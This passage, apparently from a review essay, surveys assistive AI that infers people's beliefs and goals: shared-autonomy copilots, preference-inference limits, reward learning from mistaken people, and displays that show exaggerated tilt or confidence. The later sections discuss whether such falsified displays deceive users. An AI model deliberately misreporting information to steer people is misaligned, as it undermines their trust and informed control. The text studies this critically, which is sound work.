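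The researchers then tested the teaching method with ten people, who moved their fingers in front of a webcam to guide a real robot arm around four points on a table. The software made the arm drift in one direction, which the participants had to learn to counteract. Each participant practised for about three minutes with the robot teaching and three minutes without teaching, with a different drift each time. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot was teaching (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = 0.001).

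The robot taught people about the drift by exaggerating it at first, so that they noticed it sooner. This made the arm behave worse for a short time to give them a more accurate belief. The sample was small, and all the participants had technical backgrounds, so other people might learn differently. Still, the result shows that a helper can correct a person's internal model without explaining anything, which is useful when a skill is hard to put into words.

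### Shared autonomy since 2023

Many later systems help people land the same spacecraft without estimating what they believe about it. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), the copilot is a diffusion model, a type of neural network better known for generating images. It raised people's success rate in Lunar Lander from 1.76% to 32.35%. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people succeeded 14% of the time alone and 68.2% of the time with a standard copilot, but they preferred the paper's own method, IDA, which they found easier to use and control and felt left them more autonomy. The success rates of unassisted players differ too much between these studies to rank the helpers by their results.

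Systems that help people operate robots remotely usually infer what the operator wants. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a common formulation in which the machine blends the person's command with its own, based on the inferred intent or the task. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) reports that most systems either react to problems as they occur or give general guidance about the task. They seldom predict failures, such as a part jamming, that the operator may be unable to undo.

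*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the operator's gaze and the motion of the robot arm to assign a probability to each possible goal. The system uses the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, to decide how much control to take. The "belief" in this system is the machine's estimate of the operator's goal, not the operator's idea of how the arm works.

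Reddy's approach has therefore not become standard, although Tian and colleagues have developed it further. Systems that infer only the goal can still go wrong when the operator has a false internal model. Suppose an operator wants the nearer of two cups but underestimates the arm's inertia and overshoots. A helper that assumes the operator understands the arm may infer from the overshoot that they want the farther cup, and start helping them reach it. Tracking the operator's gaze can partly correct this error, because they will probably look at the cup they want even while the arm is heading for the other one.

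## Telling a false belief from an unusual goal

The operator who overshoots the nearer cup and someone who wants the farther one may move the robot arm in exactly the same way. Both explanations then give the action the same likelihood, so under Bayes' rule, observing it does not change their relative probabilities from the prior.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money on the table, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and have worked out from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have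 concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

Suppose a friend has seen Bob's cards and can give Alice a signal:

| Bob's hand | What Alice wants | What she believes about his hand | What she does | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tens | Money | It is weaker than hers (false) | Calls | Warn her to fold |
| Four tens | Bob to win | It is stronger than hers (true) | Calls | Let her call |
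| Something weaker | Money | It is weaker than hers (true) | Calls | Let her call |
| Something weaker | Bob to win | It is stronger than hers (false) | Calls | Warn her to fold |

The friend knows the cards and still can't tell how to help. The friend can't work it out by assuming that Alice is rational, because she acts sensibly in all four rows. The friend could rely on the prior that most people at a poker table want money. That will usually work, but a helper that always does this will treat everyone with an unusual goal as mistaken.

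Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for several explanations of a person's behavior. In one example, a person looking for lunch takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at a vegetarian cafe. The person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or may have wanted the cafe all along and avoided the short route because it passes a donut store, where they would have given in to temptation.

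The program assigns probabilities to whole combinations of beliefs, tastes, impatience and randomness, because what it can conclude about one depends on the others. If the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense if they love noodles, but it is no evidence of their taste for noodles if they knew the shop was closed.

The researchers then asked 40 people to explain this route, and 31 to explain another in which someone walks past one donut store to reach a second. The three kinds of explanation people gave most often for each route were also the three the program scored highest. False beliefs and simple preferences both ranked above temptation. People therefore seem to notice the ambiguity, at least in a simple cartoon town.

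### Why one practice task is not enough

For Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues avoid Alice's problem by starting with tasks whose goals are given to the program, so only the belief is left to infer. But one such task is too few, because a false belief can then be made to fit almost anything the user does. If a user of the scrambled grid has headed for only one target, Reddy and colleagues point out, the behaviour would fit a belief that any press, from anywhere on the grid, lands them on the target next.

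This kind of answer can fit the data better than the truth. In the earlier grid example, someone who thought "left" moved them one square towards the target pressed it with probability 0.71. Suppose the program assumes that the user expects "left" to jump straight to the target, and gives that jump a value of 5 instead of 2. The probability of pressing "left" rises to e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. If the program assumed the user expected this of all four keys, it would predict random presses, because the keys would look equally good. The best fit therefore attributes a jump only to the key the user pressed in each square. The program then predicts the recorded presses almost perfectly but has learned nothing about what the user thinks the keys do.

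Adding targets removes this solution because the program has to use the same internal model for all of them. If a user presses "left" whenever the target is somewhere to the left, the program can't assume they expect the key to take them to a different square each time. Expecting to move one square left would explain every press, while expecting to move two would explain most of them but not those made when the target is right next to the user. In the simulations, the program's estimates became more accurate with more practice targets.

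Another remedy is to assume that the user's beliefs stay close to the real physics. The restriction described earlier, under which the user can only mistake one real action for another, does this by defining the believed physics as

T_φ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) f_φ(b | s, a)

Here f_φ(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who presses a in state s means to take the real action b. In the grid, each press then has at most four possible results instead of 49.

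The restriction had mixed results when the keys' effects varied between squares, and it can't work if the person expects an effect that no real action has. The simulated user who ignored inertia expected each press to move the point by the same amount, however fast it was already going. No key does that to a moving point, so the restriction would have excluded the user's belief. It would exclude Bill's belief about his thermostat for the same reason. A prior that initially favors true beliefs without ruling out false ones is safer, because enough evidence can overcome it.

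### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of this assumes that people plan sensibly given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. Their *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the person's policy, then p(R) = π. The observer sees π and wants to know p and R.

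Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is very short: for any R, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Three explanations of this sort fit everyone. Applied to the man who drinks the petrol, they are:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | He does what he does regardless of reward |
| To perform exactly the actions he performs | He always takes the action he likes best |
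| To avoid exactly the actions he performs | He always takes the action he likes least |

The ordinary explanation, that he wants gin and thinks this is gin, fits his behaviour no better than these do. More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Whatever a helper does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

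Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The three strange explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be. Also, if the planner p and reward function R are correct, reversing both gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

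The researchers also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the strange ones. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. The argument about opposite preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture.

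To escape the result, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and which can't be derived from behaviour alone. The softmax rule is one such assumption. It excludes the man who wants nothing, because under it he would act at random, and the man who does what he likes least, but not the man who wants to do exactly what he does. Reddy and colleagues ruled out that last explanation in their reward-learning test by attaching rewards to squares on the grid instead of to key presses. Their practice tasks with known goals also add information from outside the behaviour.

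Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, object that the impossibility result applies only when the planner is unknown. If the observer knows the rule that turns goals and beliefs into behaviour, it can't invent a new rule to fit any goal. They are right, but they accept that several pairs of goals and beliefs may still fit the behaviour equally well. In the poker example, Alice plans rationally in every row of the table, and several pairs still fit what she does.

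### Learning rewards from people who are mistaken

Reddy and colleagues tested how much a false belief distorts what a program learns about someone's goals. They used the simulated users on a grid whose keys were scrambled the same way everywhere. When such a user presses "left" and moves down, a program built on the assumption that users understand the keys will infer that the user wanted to go down.

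Reddy and colleagues compared three methods. For each, they worked out the best way to collect the rewards the program had inferred, then measured how much of the user's true reward this would earn. The method that assumed the user understood the keys failed to learn what the user wanted. Estimating the belief and the rewards together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the belief first and then using it to infer the rewards. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as support for this result. But learning the belief first relies on practice tasks with known goals, so some of its advantage comes from having more information.

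A false belief doesn't always distort the inferred rewards this much. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which a person underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred rewards depended more on how much this mistake changed the person's actions than on how large the mistake was.

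People can also teach a machine by rating its behaviour, and false beliefs can distort their ratings. Gong and Zhang give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, although avoiding it was the right choice. Their program assumes that a person's rating is

highest possible rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

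where each π(a | s) is the probability that the person, given their beliefs, would have wanted the robot to make that move. The program looks for the belief and the reward function that best explain the ratings. In simulations with 49 squares, the person was wrong about what the robot's four actions did. The numbers below show how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones, so lower is better.

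| Method | Person confuses up and down | Person confuses all four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's program | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| An older method that also estimates both together, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's program, assuming true beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 28.02 |

When the person confused up and down, the two methods that assumed true beliefs inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences. Estimating belief and reward together seems more promising here than in Reddy and colleagues' test, but the programs in the two tests had different evidence. Gong and Zhang's robot moved at random, so the simulated person rated moves they would never have chosen.

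They also ran a study in which people rated a robot fetching coffee. In the rain, the robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but that might make it spill the coffee. Twelve participants saw a humanoid robot and another twelve saw a mobile robot. The researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). Participants also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The program inferred both differences correctly from the ratings alone. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were true inferred that they cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. The groups were small, and participants had no way of knowing the spill rates in advance, but the example shows how a false belief about a machine can look like a preference.

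To keep the calculation manageable, Gong and Zhang's program stores its estimate of the belief separately from its estimate of the rewards. It therefore can't represent a conclusion in which one depends on the other, such as that the walker probably loves noodles if they thought the noodle shop was open, but not necessarily otherwise. It would have the same difficulty with Alice.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether changing people's beliefs changes their feedback when the goal stays the same. The 211 participants helped plan an elf's route past cliffs to a cookie. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants who thought slipping was more likely gave feedback that favoured safer routes. This effect did not differ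 significantly whether participants chose between two routes, dragged a route into a new shape or placed obstacles to make the elf replan. Asking for a different type of feedback is therefore unlikely to remove the influence of people's beliefs.

The instructions also affected feedback in ways that participants' risk ratings did not explain. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground without telling them which route to choose.

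In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give a mathematical way to separate people's goals from their beliefs when they choose between short clips of behaviour. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes a step to the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes two steps elsewhere. Someone who wrongly thinks that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer the first clip. A program that assumes this person understands the grid may infer that they value the left edge for its own sake.

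Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The r terms are the rewards for the steps in the clip, and V is how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends. The mistake about the edge raises V there, so the program doesn't have to attribute its effect to r. They prove that if a person's choices between clips reflect a consistent picture of what will happen next, even a wrong one, any r and V that fit all those choices give the person's true preferences.

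The theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it makes an assumption about how people choose. It also assumes the person believes that nothing in a clip permanently affects the future. That seems reasonable for a robot moving around a grid, but less so for someone deciding whether to drink from an unknown bottle.

### Students' misconceptions

Teachers usually know the goal because they set the task, which makes it easier to identify a false belief. *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012) describes an experiment in which 25 people learned to fly a simulated spaceship with unfamiliar buttons. Participants planned flights to given destinations and used menus to report what they thought each button did. A program inferred these beliefs from the flight plans, and its best guess matched the reported beliefs for 73% of plans.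 When several beliefs could explain the same plan, the program tended to give them similar probabilities. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) reports that a model of this kind was about as accurate as human observers, which suggests that some of the remaining ambiguity came from the actions themselves.

The earlier paper also used data from 127 students who had played a game about cell biology. The program's inferences about their beliefs predicted how well they did on a later test.

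Identifying a misconception doesn't guarantee better teaching. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, applied the approach to algebra, where common errors include moving a term across an equation without changing its sign. Their program used the milder kind of prior, which favours correct understanding unless a student's work gives enough evidence against it. Of the 164 people who completed the study, some received a lesson on the skill the program rated as their weakest, and others received one chosen at random.

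Both groups improved, and the personalised lessons were not reliably better. The researchers had anticipated one possible reason, which is that people who struggle with one skill often struggle with several, so a random lesson has a good chance of being useful. However, lessons on skills people were far from mastering helped more than lessons on skills they had already mastered.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026) considers students with more than one misunderstanding. In one simulated breakfast task, a student has confused the salt with the sugar and doesn't check which is which, so they add sugar to the egg. This is clearly a mistake because the task calls for salt, but someone at home might do the same thing because they like sweet eggs.

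### Evidence that can break the tie

When the possible mistake is about how things are now, a record of what the person has seen is often enough to tell a false belief from an unusual goal. If Alice has glimpsed Bob's four tens and still calls, she is probably not trying to win money. Likewise, a cook who reads the label before putting sugar on an egg probably wants sugar. In another experiment, Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and showed them two earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the vegetarian cafe. People then rated temptation as a better explanation than a desire for variety or a simple preference.

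Past tasks are more useful when the mistake is about what an action does, as with Bill's thermostat. If the helper knows what the person wanted in those tasks, their actions are evidence of what they believed. Similarly, the helper can infer what a person wants from cases where it knows what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could learn what Alice wants by watching her play hands in which she knows Bob's cards. Both approaches are less reliable if the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can infer such a person's preferences with guaranteed accuracy under some conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

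The helper also needs to watch for long enough. In a simulation from *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), a learner who can see only nearby squares is looking for a purple key and happens to approach a yellow one. After ten moves, one teacher would conclude that the learner can see everything and wants the yellow key. Another, with a more accurate model of how the learner behaves, would recognise the limited view but remain unsure about the goal.

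The person's reaction to the outcome can be strong evidence of their goal. Suppose the friend thinks Alice is equally likely to want money or to want Bob to win. If she would look dismayed at the four tens 90% of the time if she wanted money, and 10% of the time if she wanted Bob to win, then her dismay raises the probability that she wants money from 0.5 to 0.9. But by then she has lost the hand, so this evidence is most useful when mistakes do little harm or the situation will recur. Some mistakes never produce a surprise. Shaheen and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly thinks a route is dangerous may never let the robot try it.

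The helper can also ask, but the question has to distinguish between the explanations. Alice would answer yes to "Do you want to call?" in every row of the table, just as the gin drinker would say he wants what is in the bottle. The friend would learn more by asking what she thinks Bob has, or whether she is hoping to win. Gong and Zhang asked their participants one question about the robot's chances of spilling the coffee and another about how much they minded it getting wet, and the answers matched what the program later inferred from the ratings. Asking works less well for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as landing a spacecraft. Alice is also unlikely to admit in front of Bob that she is trying to lose.

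## Changing the display so that the person believes the truth

The helper in Lunar Lander changed the player's commands, but it could instead change what the player sees. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) call this assistive state estimation. It is for people who receive accurate information but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, drivers tend to think that a car in a curved side mirror is farther away than it is. A screen in place of the mirror could show the car larger, so that the driver's first impression would be right.

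This is a way of correcting a belief about the state, but what the person sees may be false if taken at face value.

### Choosing what to show

The helper forms its own belief about the state, b(s), from the true observations. It also has a model of the person, which predicts the belief b_H(s | õ) they would form on seeing a display õ. It then shows the display that brings the two beliefs closest together:

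õ = argmin_õ D_KL( b(s) ‖ b_H(s | õ) )

Both beliefs also depend on earlier observations and actions. D_KL is the same measure of divergence as before.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the lander is tilted 12 degrees and the player reads any tilt as 60% of what the indicator shows. If both beliefs are bell curves with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 18.

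| Indicator shows | Player believes the tilt is | Divergence from the helper's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 12° (the true tilt) | 7.2° | 1.28 |
| 16° | 9.6° | 0.32 |
| 20° | 12° | 0 |
| 24° | 14.4° | 0.32 |

The helper should show 20 degrees, which is 12 divided by 0.6. In their own version of the game, Reddy and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead of a fixed percentage:

believed tilt = −π + 2π / (1 + exp(−(θ₀ + θ₁ × shown tilt)))

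Angles are in radians. The helper has to estimate θ₀ and θ₁ for each player, then invert the curve to find the angle that the player will read as the true one. The researchers expected players to notice a severe tilt but miss a slight one, which is a problem because the thrusters need time to bring the lander upright.

### Learning how the person misreads the display

The helper learns the person's bias from tasks with known goals, much as the earlier Lunar Lander helper learned the physics that players had in mind. After each round, it asks what the person was trying to do and works out a near-optimal policy, π, for that goal. It then assumes that the person followed this policy but was wrong about the state:

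P(a | what the person saw) = Σ_s π(a | s) × b_θ(s | what the person saw)

The probability of an action is the chance that someone in state s would take it, averaged over the states the person might believe they are in. The helper chooses the θ that makes all the recorded actions most probable.

Suppose a player who wants to stay level picks the correct thruster with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−believed tilt / 5)), with the tilt in degrees. When the indicator shows 10 degrees, a player who reads it accurately picks correctly 88% of the time, and one who reads it as 6 degrees picks correctly 77% of the time. A score of 77 correct picks out of 100 is more than 100 times as likely from the player who misreads the indicator as from the one who reads it accurately.

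However, like the earlier helper, this one can mistake clumsy play for a false belief. If a player reads the indicator perfectly but sometimes hits the wrong key, the helper may exaggerate the tilt even though the player has no bias. This might improve their flying by giving them a false belief, since the formula predicts fewer errors at larger tilts, so better performance doesn't prove that a player's belief has become more accurate.

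### Four tasks

Twelve people did four tasks. In the first two, the researchers assumed a particular limit on the person's perception. In the other two, the helper had to learn the bias.

| Task | What the helper showed | Result | Did the order of conditions vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a digit from one row of pixels at a time | The row it expected to be most informative | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with random rows | Yes |
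| Driving with delayed images | A prediction of the current image | Higher score (F(1,11) = 41.01, p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Navigating with an incomplete mental map | Objects the person could locate | Faster progress to the goal (F(1,11) = 18.02, p < 0.01) | Only partly: the learned helper always came last |
| Keeping the lander level | An altered tilt indicator | Less tilt (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05) | No: the helper always came second |

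In the digit task, the helper tended to start with rows near the middle that contained a lot of ink. This worked much better than showing the rows from top to bottom, but only slightly better than choosing them at random. The helper only selected which rows to show and did not falsify any pixels.

The driving game switched between live video and a frozen image every quarter of a second. The helper received the same delayed images as the driver, so it predicted the current view from the last live images and the driver's steering. Without help, drivers knew that the picture was sometimes delayed (6.83 on a seven-point scale of agreement) but steered as if it were current, so telling them about the delay would have added little. With the helper, they steered better but were less aware of the delay (4.25). That could be a disadvantage when a prediction is wrong, and in simulations the predictions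 became less accurate as the delay grew.

In the navigation task, people had to work out where they were on a 25-square grid from the name of one object in front of them. They had a map, but the researchers had left some objects off it. A naive helper assumed the map was complete, so it kept naming distinctive objects that people couldn't place. The learning helper correctly estimated that people were ignoring these objects and switched to distinctive objects that were on the map, again showing only true information. The average rating for "I was often able to infer my current position and orientation" was 5.50 without help, 5.67 with the naive helper and 6.83 with the learning one.

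The lander task is the clearest case of a false display. The helper tended to exaggerate the tilt, by different amounts for different players. The benefit was less consistent than in the driving game. Judging from the F values, the average improvement was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the players' individual improvements, compared with about 1.8 times for driving. With the helper, players agreed more strongly that they could tell when the lander was tilted (6.33 against 5.67), but their agreement that they could straighten it in time did not increase significantly (4.58 against 4.42).

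The learned helpers needed data from earlier rounds, so they could not come first, and practice might explain some of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues point out that performance was fairly steady until the learned helper was introduced, then improved sharply. This makes gradual practice a poor explanation, but the exaggerated indicator may itself have trained the players. *Error Fields* describes research in which exaggerating people's movement errors helped them learn, although too much exaggeration was harmful. A third set of rounds with the unexaggerated indicator would have helped to separate these explanations. Players should get worse again if the helper had only been compensating for their misreading, but not if they had learned to fly better.

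The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure what real players believed. They could measure the beliefs of simulated users, including one who had to find the way around a house from descriptions of single objects. The helper raised this user's success rate from 73% to 100%. The probability the user gave to their true position and direction rose from about 18% to 49% (converted from average log-likelihoods). The method can therefore produce truer beliefs when the helper's model of the user is correct, as it was here.

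### Helping without knowing the goal

Once the helper has learned the person's bias, it does not need to know what they are trying to do. A pilot with an accurate idea of the lander's tilt can land between the flags or fly somewhere else. The earlier Lunar Lander helper could also assist with unknown goals, but when the helper changes the display, the person still chooses every action.

In *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, Buehler and Weisswange (2020) instead choose information by its effect on the person's actions. Their helper receives the same reward as the person, minus a penalty for each message. For every possible message, it predicts what the person would then believe, what they would do and how well that would turn out. This requires knowing the person's goal.

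In one simulation, a person walks through a grid towards a goal. She thinks a door on the shorter route is open, but it is closed. The penalty is 1 point for each step and 1.5 for each message. She is also unsure of her starting position, so the helper can infer little from her first turn. When she turns again, towards the door, the helper infers that she is right about the goal and wrong about the door. It tells her that the door is closed, and she takes the longer route. If it had only warned her or suggested the next move, she would not have known whether she was wrong about the door or the goal. In another case, she is about to see the closed door for herself, so the helper avoids the penalty by not sending a message.

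The two approaches can recommend different messages. Buehler and Weisswange describe a person who is wrong about where the goal is and doesn't know whether the door is open. Telling her the true location would make things worse, because she would first go to check the door, which is closed. Their helper therefore does not correct her false belief yet.

A helper that only compared beliefs might make the wrong choice. Suppose the person assigns a 5% probability to the goal's true location and a 50% probability to the door being closed, which it is. Telling her about the goal would reduce the divergence by log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, while telling her about the door would reduce it by log 2, or about 0.7. If the helper could send only one message, it would tell her about the goal, and she would head for the closed door. Making someone's beliefs more accurate overall doesn't always help them,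 and the helper can't tell when it won't help without knowing the goal.

However, Buehler and Weisswange's helper has to be right about the goal, and they demonstrated it only with simulated people. *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) extended the approach to more complex tasks.

### Whether a false reading is a deception

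Reddy and colleagues describe their method as a way to "trick" the person into a correct estimate (their quotation marks). One might object that the helper is deceiving someone even if that person ends up believing the truth.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a way that makes this objection more precise. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first agent does not believe it. In the tilt example, the player correctly believes that the lander is tilted by 12 degrees, so the helper has not deceived them about the tilt. But the player may also believe that the indicator is drawn at the lander's real angle. If so, the helper has deceived them about the indicator, because that belief is false, the helper doesn't share it, and the display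 is meant to affect how the player steers.

Lying differs from deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a lie in the traditional sense as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. Saying something untrue to a listener who distrusts you, so that they will conclude something true, is not a lie in this sense. The exaggerated indicator is similar because the helper does not want the player to believe the tilt is 20 degrees. But the player may never notice that the reading is false, unlike the distrustful listener, who rejects the false statement.

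The case also differs from the "white lies" that Buehler and Weisswange discuss, in which the helper says something false so that the person takes the right action, though on a false belief. Their helper can't tell such lies, and they warn that these messages could damage trust and are ethically controversial.

The obvious remedy is to tell the player about the exaggeration. Each displayed angle corresponds to one true angle, so a player who knew the rule could work backwards. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that even when an assistant hides information, a person who knows its policy can have *calibrated* beliefs, meaning probabilities that match how often things are true. They therefore call the hiding "interference" and not "deception". They contrast such a person with someone who reads 37 degrees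 on a thermometer and assumes that the temperature is 37.

But telling the player that the display has been changed could undo the help. A player who already reads the 20-degree indicator as 12 degrees might respond by discounting it again, to 7.2 degrees. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* describes an earlier experiment in which people controlled a display with the combined force of their fingers. Those who knew that the display gave some fingers extra weight adjusted immediately, while the others kept pressing as before. The helper could perhaps learn how an informed player reads the indicator and choose the angle accordingly, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

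### A second instrument

In the lander experiment, the researchers blended the lander's body into the background. This made the tilt indicator more prominent and left the players with little else to compare it with.

Suppose the body were clearly visible, and the player misread its tilt in the same way. With a true tilt of 12 degrees, they would judge the body to be at 7.2 degrees and the exaggerated indicator at 12. If they averaged the two, they would believe the tilt was 9.6 degrees. To raise the average to 12, the helper would have to show 28 degrees on the indicator, which the player would read as 16.8. The larger gap would make the player more likely to notice the conflict and stop trusting one or both of them.

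People who misjudge angles can still read digits. If the screen also displayed the tilt as "12°", the number would agree with what the player sees on the exaggerated indicator but not with the honest indicator, which they read as 7.2°. A second instrument is therefore a problem only if it conflicts with the first *as the person perceives them*. However, the exaggerated indicator would mislead an instructor without the bias, who would think the lander was tilted by 20 degrees.

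### When the person adapts or the display goes away

Like the earlier helper, this one assumes the person's bias stays the same. Reddy and colleagues respond that, in practice, adaptation "tends to improve performance, rather than hurt it". The evidence is limited, because each lander player used the helper for only ten rounds of about ten seconds each. The helper can update its model after each round, so it might keep up with gradual changes. Until it caught up, a player who had learned to read angles accurately would overcorrect.

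Removing the altered display could cause a different problem. A player who starts with no bias might learn, from how the lander moves, that an indicator at 20 degrees means a tilt of 12. If the accurate indicator then returns and shows 12 degrees, the player may apply the same discount and believe the tilt is 7.2, so the altered display would have created the bias it was meant to cancel.

Something like this happens when researchers rotate what people see as they reach for a target. *Concurrent Implicit Adaptation to Multiple Opposite Perturbations* reports that people's aim was off at first and then recovered, and that they missed in the opposite direction once the rotation stopped. Their display had been accurate before the rotation, so the distortion caused errors they could learn from. A display that exactly cancels an existing bias might produce no errors and so no learning. The player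 would then go back to misreading the undistorted indicator as soon as the helper was gone.

Later studies have altered a different kind of display, the percentage showing how confident an AI system is in its advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model of how people use such advice, then used it to choose how far to overstate the confidence. People had been changing their answers only about half the time, even though the advice was usually better than their own first guess. Among British participants, the overstated confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings and 1.7 for recognising cities. The researchers aimed to improve people's answers, not the accuracy of their beliefs about the advice. They acknowledge that the display can mislead people and say that the method is not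 ready for practical use. They did not study how people adapt to it over time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, likewise found that an AI's confidence was more useful when the researchers adjusted it to fit people's confidence in their own judgements.

Overstating confidence can also do harm. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave people advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI displayed an average confidence of 80%, its advice raised people's accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 when it displayed 70%. Only 26% of participants noticed the overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the overconfidence and gave feedback on each answer, and 74% then recognised it. But these participants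 also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results were no better overall. Vodrahalli and colleagues' study may have had a different outcome because it tailored the overstatement to how people use advice and its AI was more accurate.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to judge the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after seeing predictions from an AI that was about 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When participants later worked without the AI, only the first group's calibration had improved.

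The novices had been too sure of themselves, and the cautious AI displayed confidence closer to what their own performance justified. Their confidence became less extreme in general, but they were no better than the other groups at telling which cells deserved more confidence. All the testing was done in one session, so the improvement may not last. Understating the AI's confidence helped with teaching, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues overstated it to improve people's immediate answers.

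Hegeman and colleagues do not think their result justifies secretly misreporting a model's confidence. They recommend keeping the accurate figure available and disclosing any version altered for teaching. In Lunar Lander, the display could show the true tilt in digits beside an indicator labelled as exaggerated.

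## Robots that speak only when the mistake matters

A robot cooking with someone could keep that person's beliefs accurate by announcing everything it does, but most of the announcements would be useless, because people can see a lot for themselves and many of their mistakes make no difference. A robot that never spoke, though, would sometimes leave its partner waiting for something that had already happened.

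Some planners try to avoid both problems by simulating the person's beliefs. Before the task begins, they predict what the robot and the person are likely to do and what the person will believe at each step. They add a message to the plan only where a false belief would interfere with the task. MindHelper's robot also stays silent until a false belief hinders someone, but these planners can have the robot speak before the person gets stuck.

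### Predicting what the person will notice

*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes a planner of this kind for a robot and a person who share a task. The robot controls only its own actions and must predict the person's. When the person could reasonably do several things, the robot prepares a branch of the plan for each.

Like Leonardo, the planner keeps a separate set of beliefs for the person. But Leonardo tracks what a person has already seen, whereas the planner has to predict what they will have seen by a later step. To do this, it divides facts into observable and inferable ones. Suppose a robot puts sugar in a man's coffee while he isn't paying attention, then pushes the cup towards him. When he looks up, he can see that the cup has moved, because its position is observable. Whether the coffee contains sugar is inferable, so he would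 know it only if he had watched the robot add it.

In this model, a person's beliefs can change when the person acts, watches the robot act, enters a room and sees the observable facts there, or hears about a fact from the robot. Otherwise their beliefs stay the same, even if the facts have changed.

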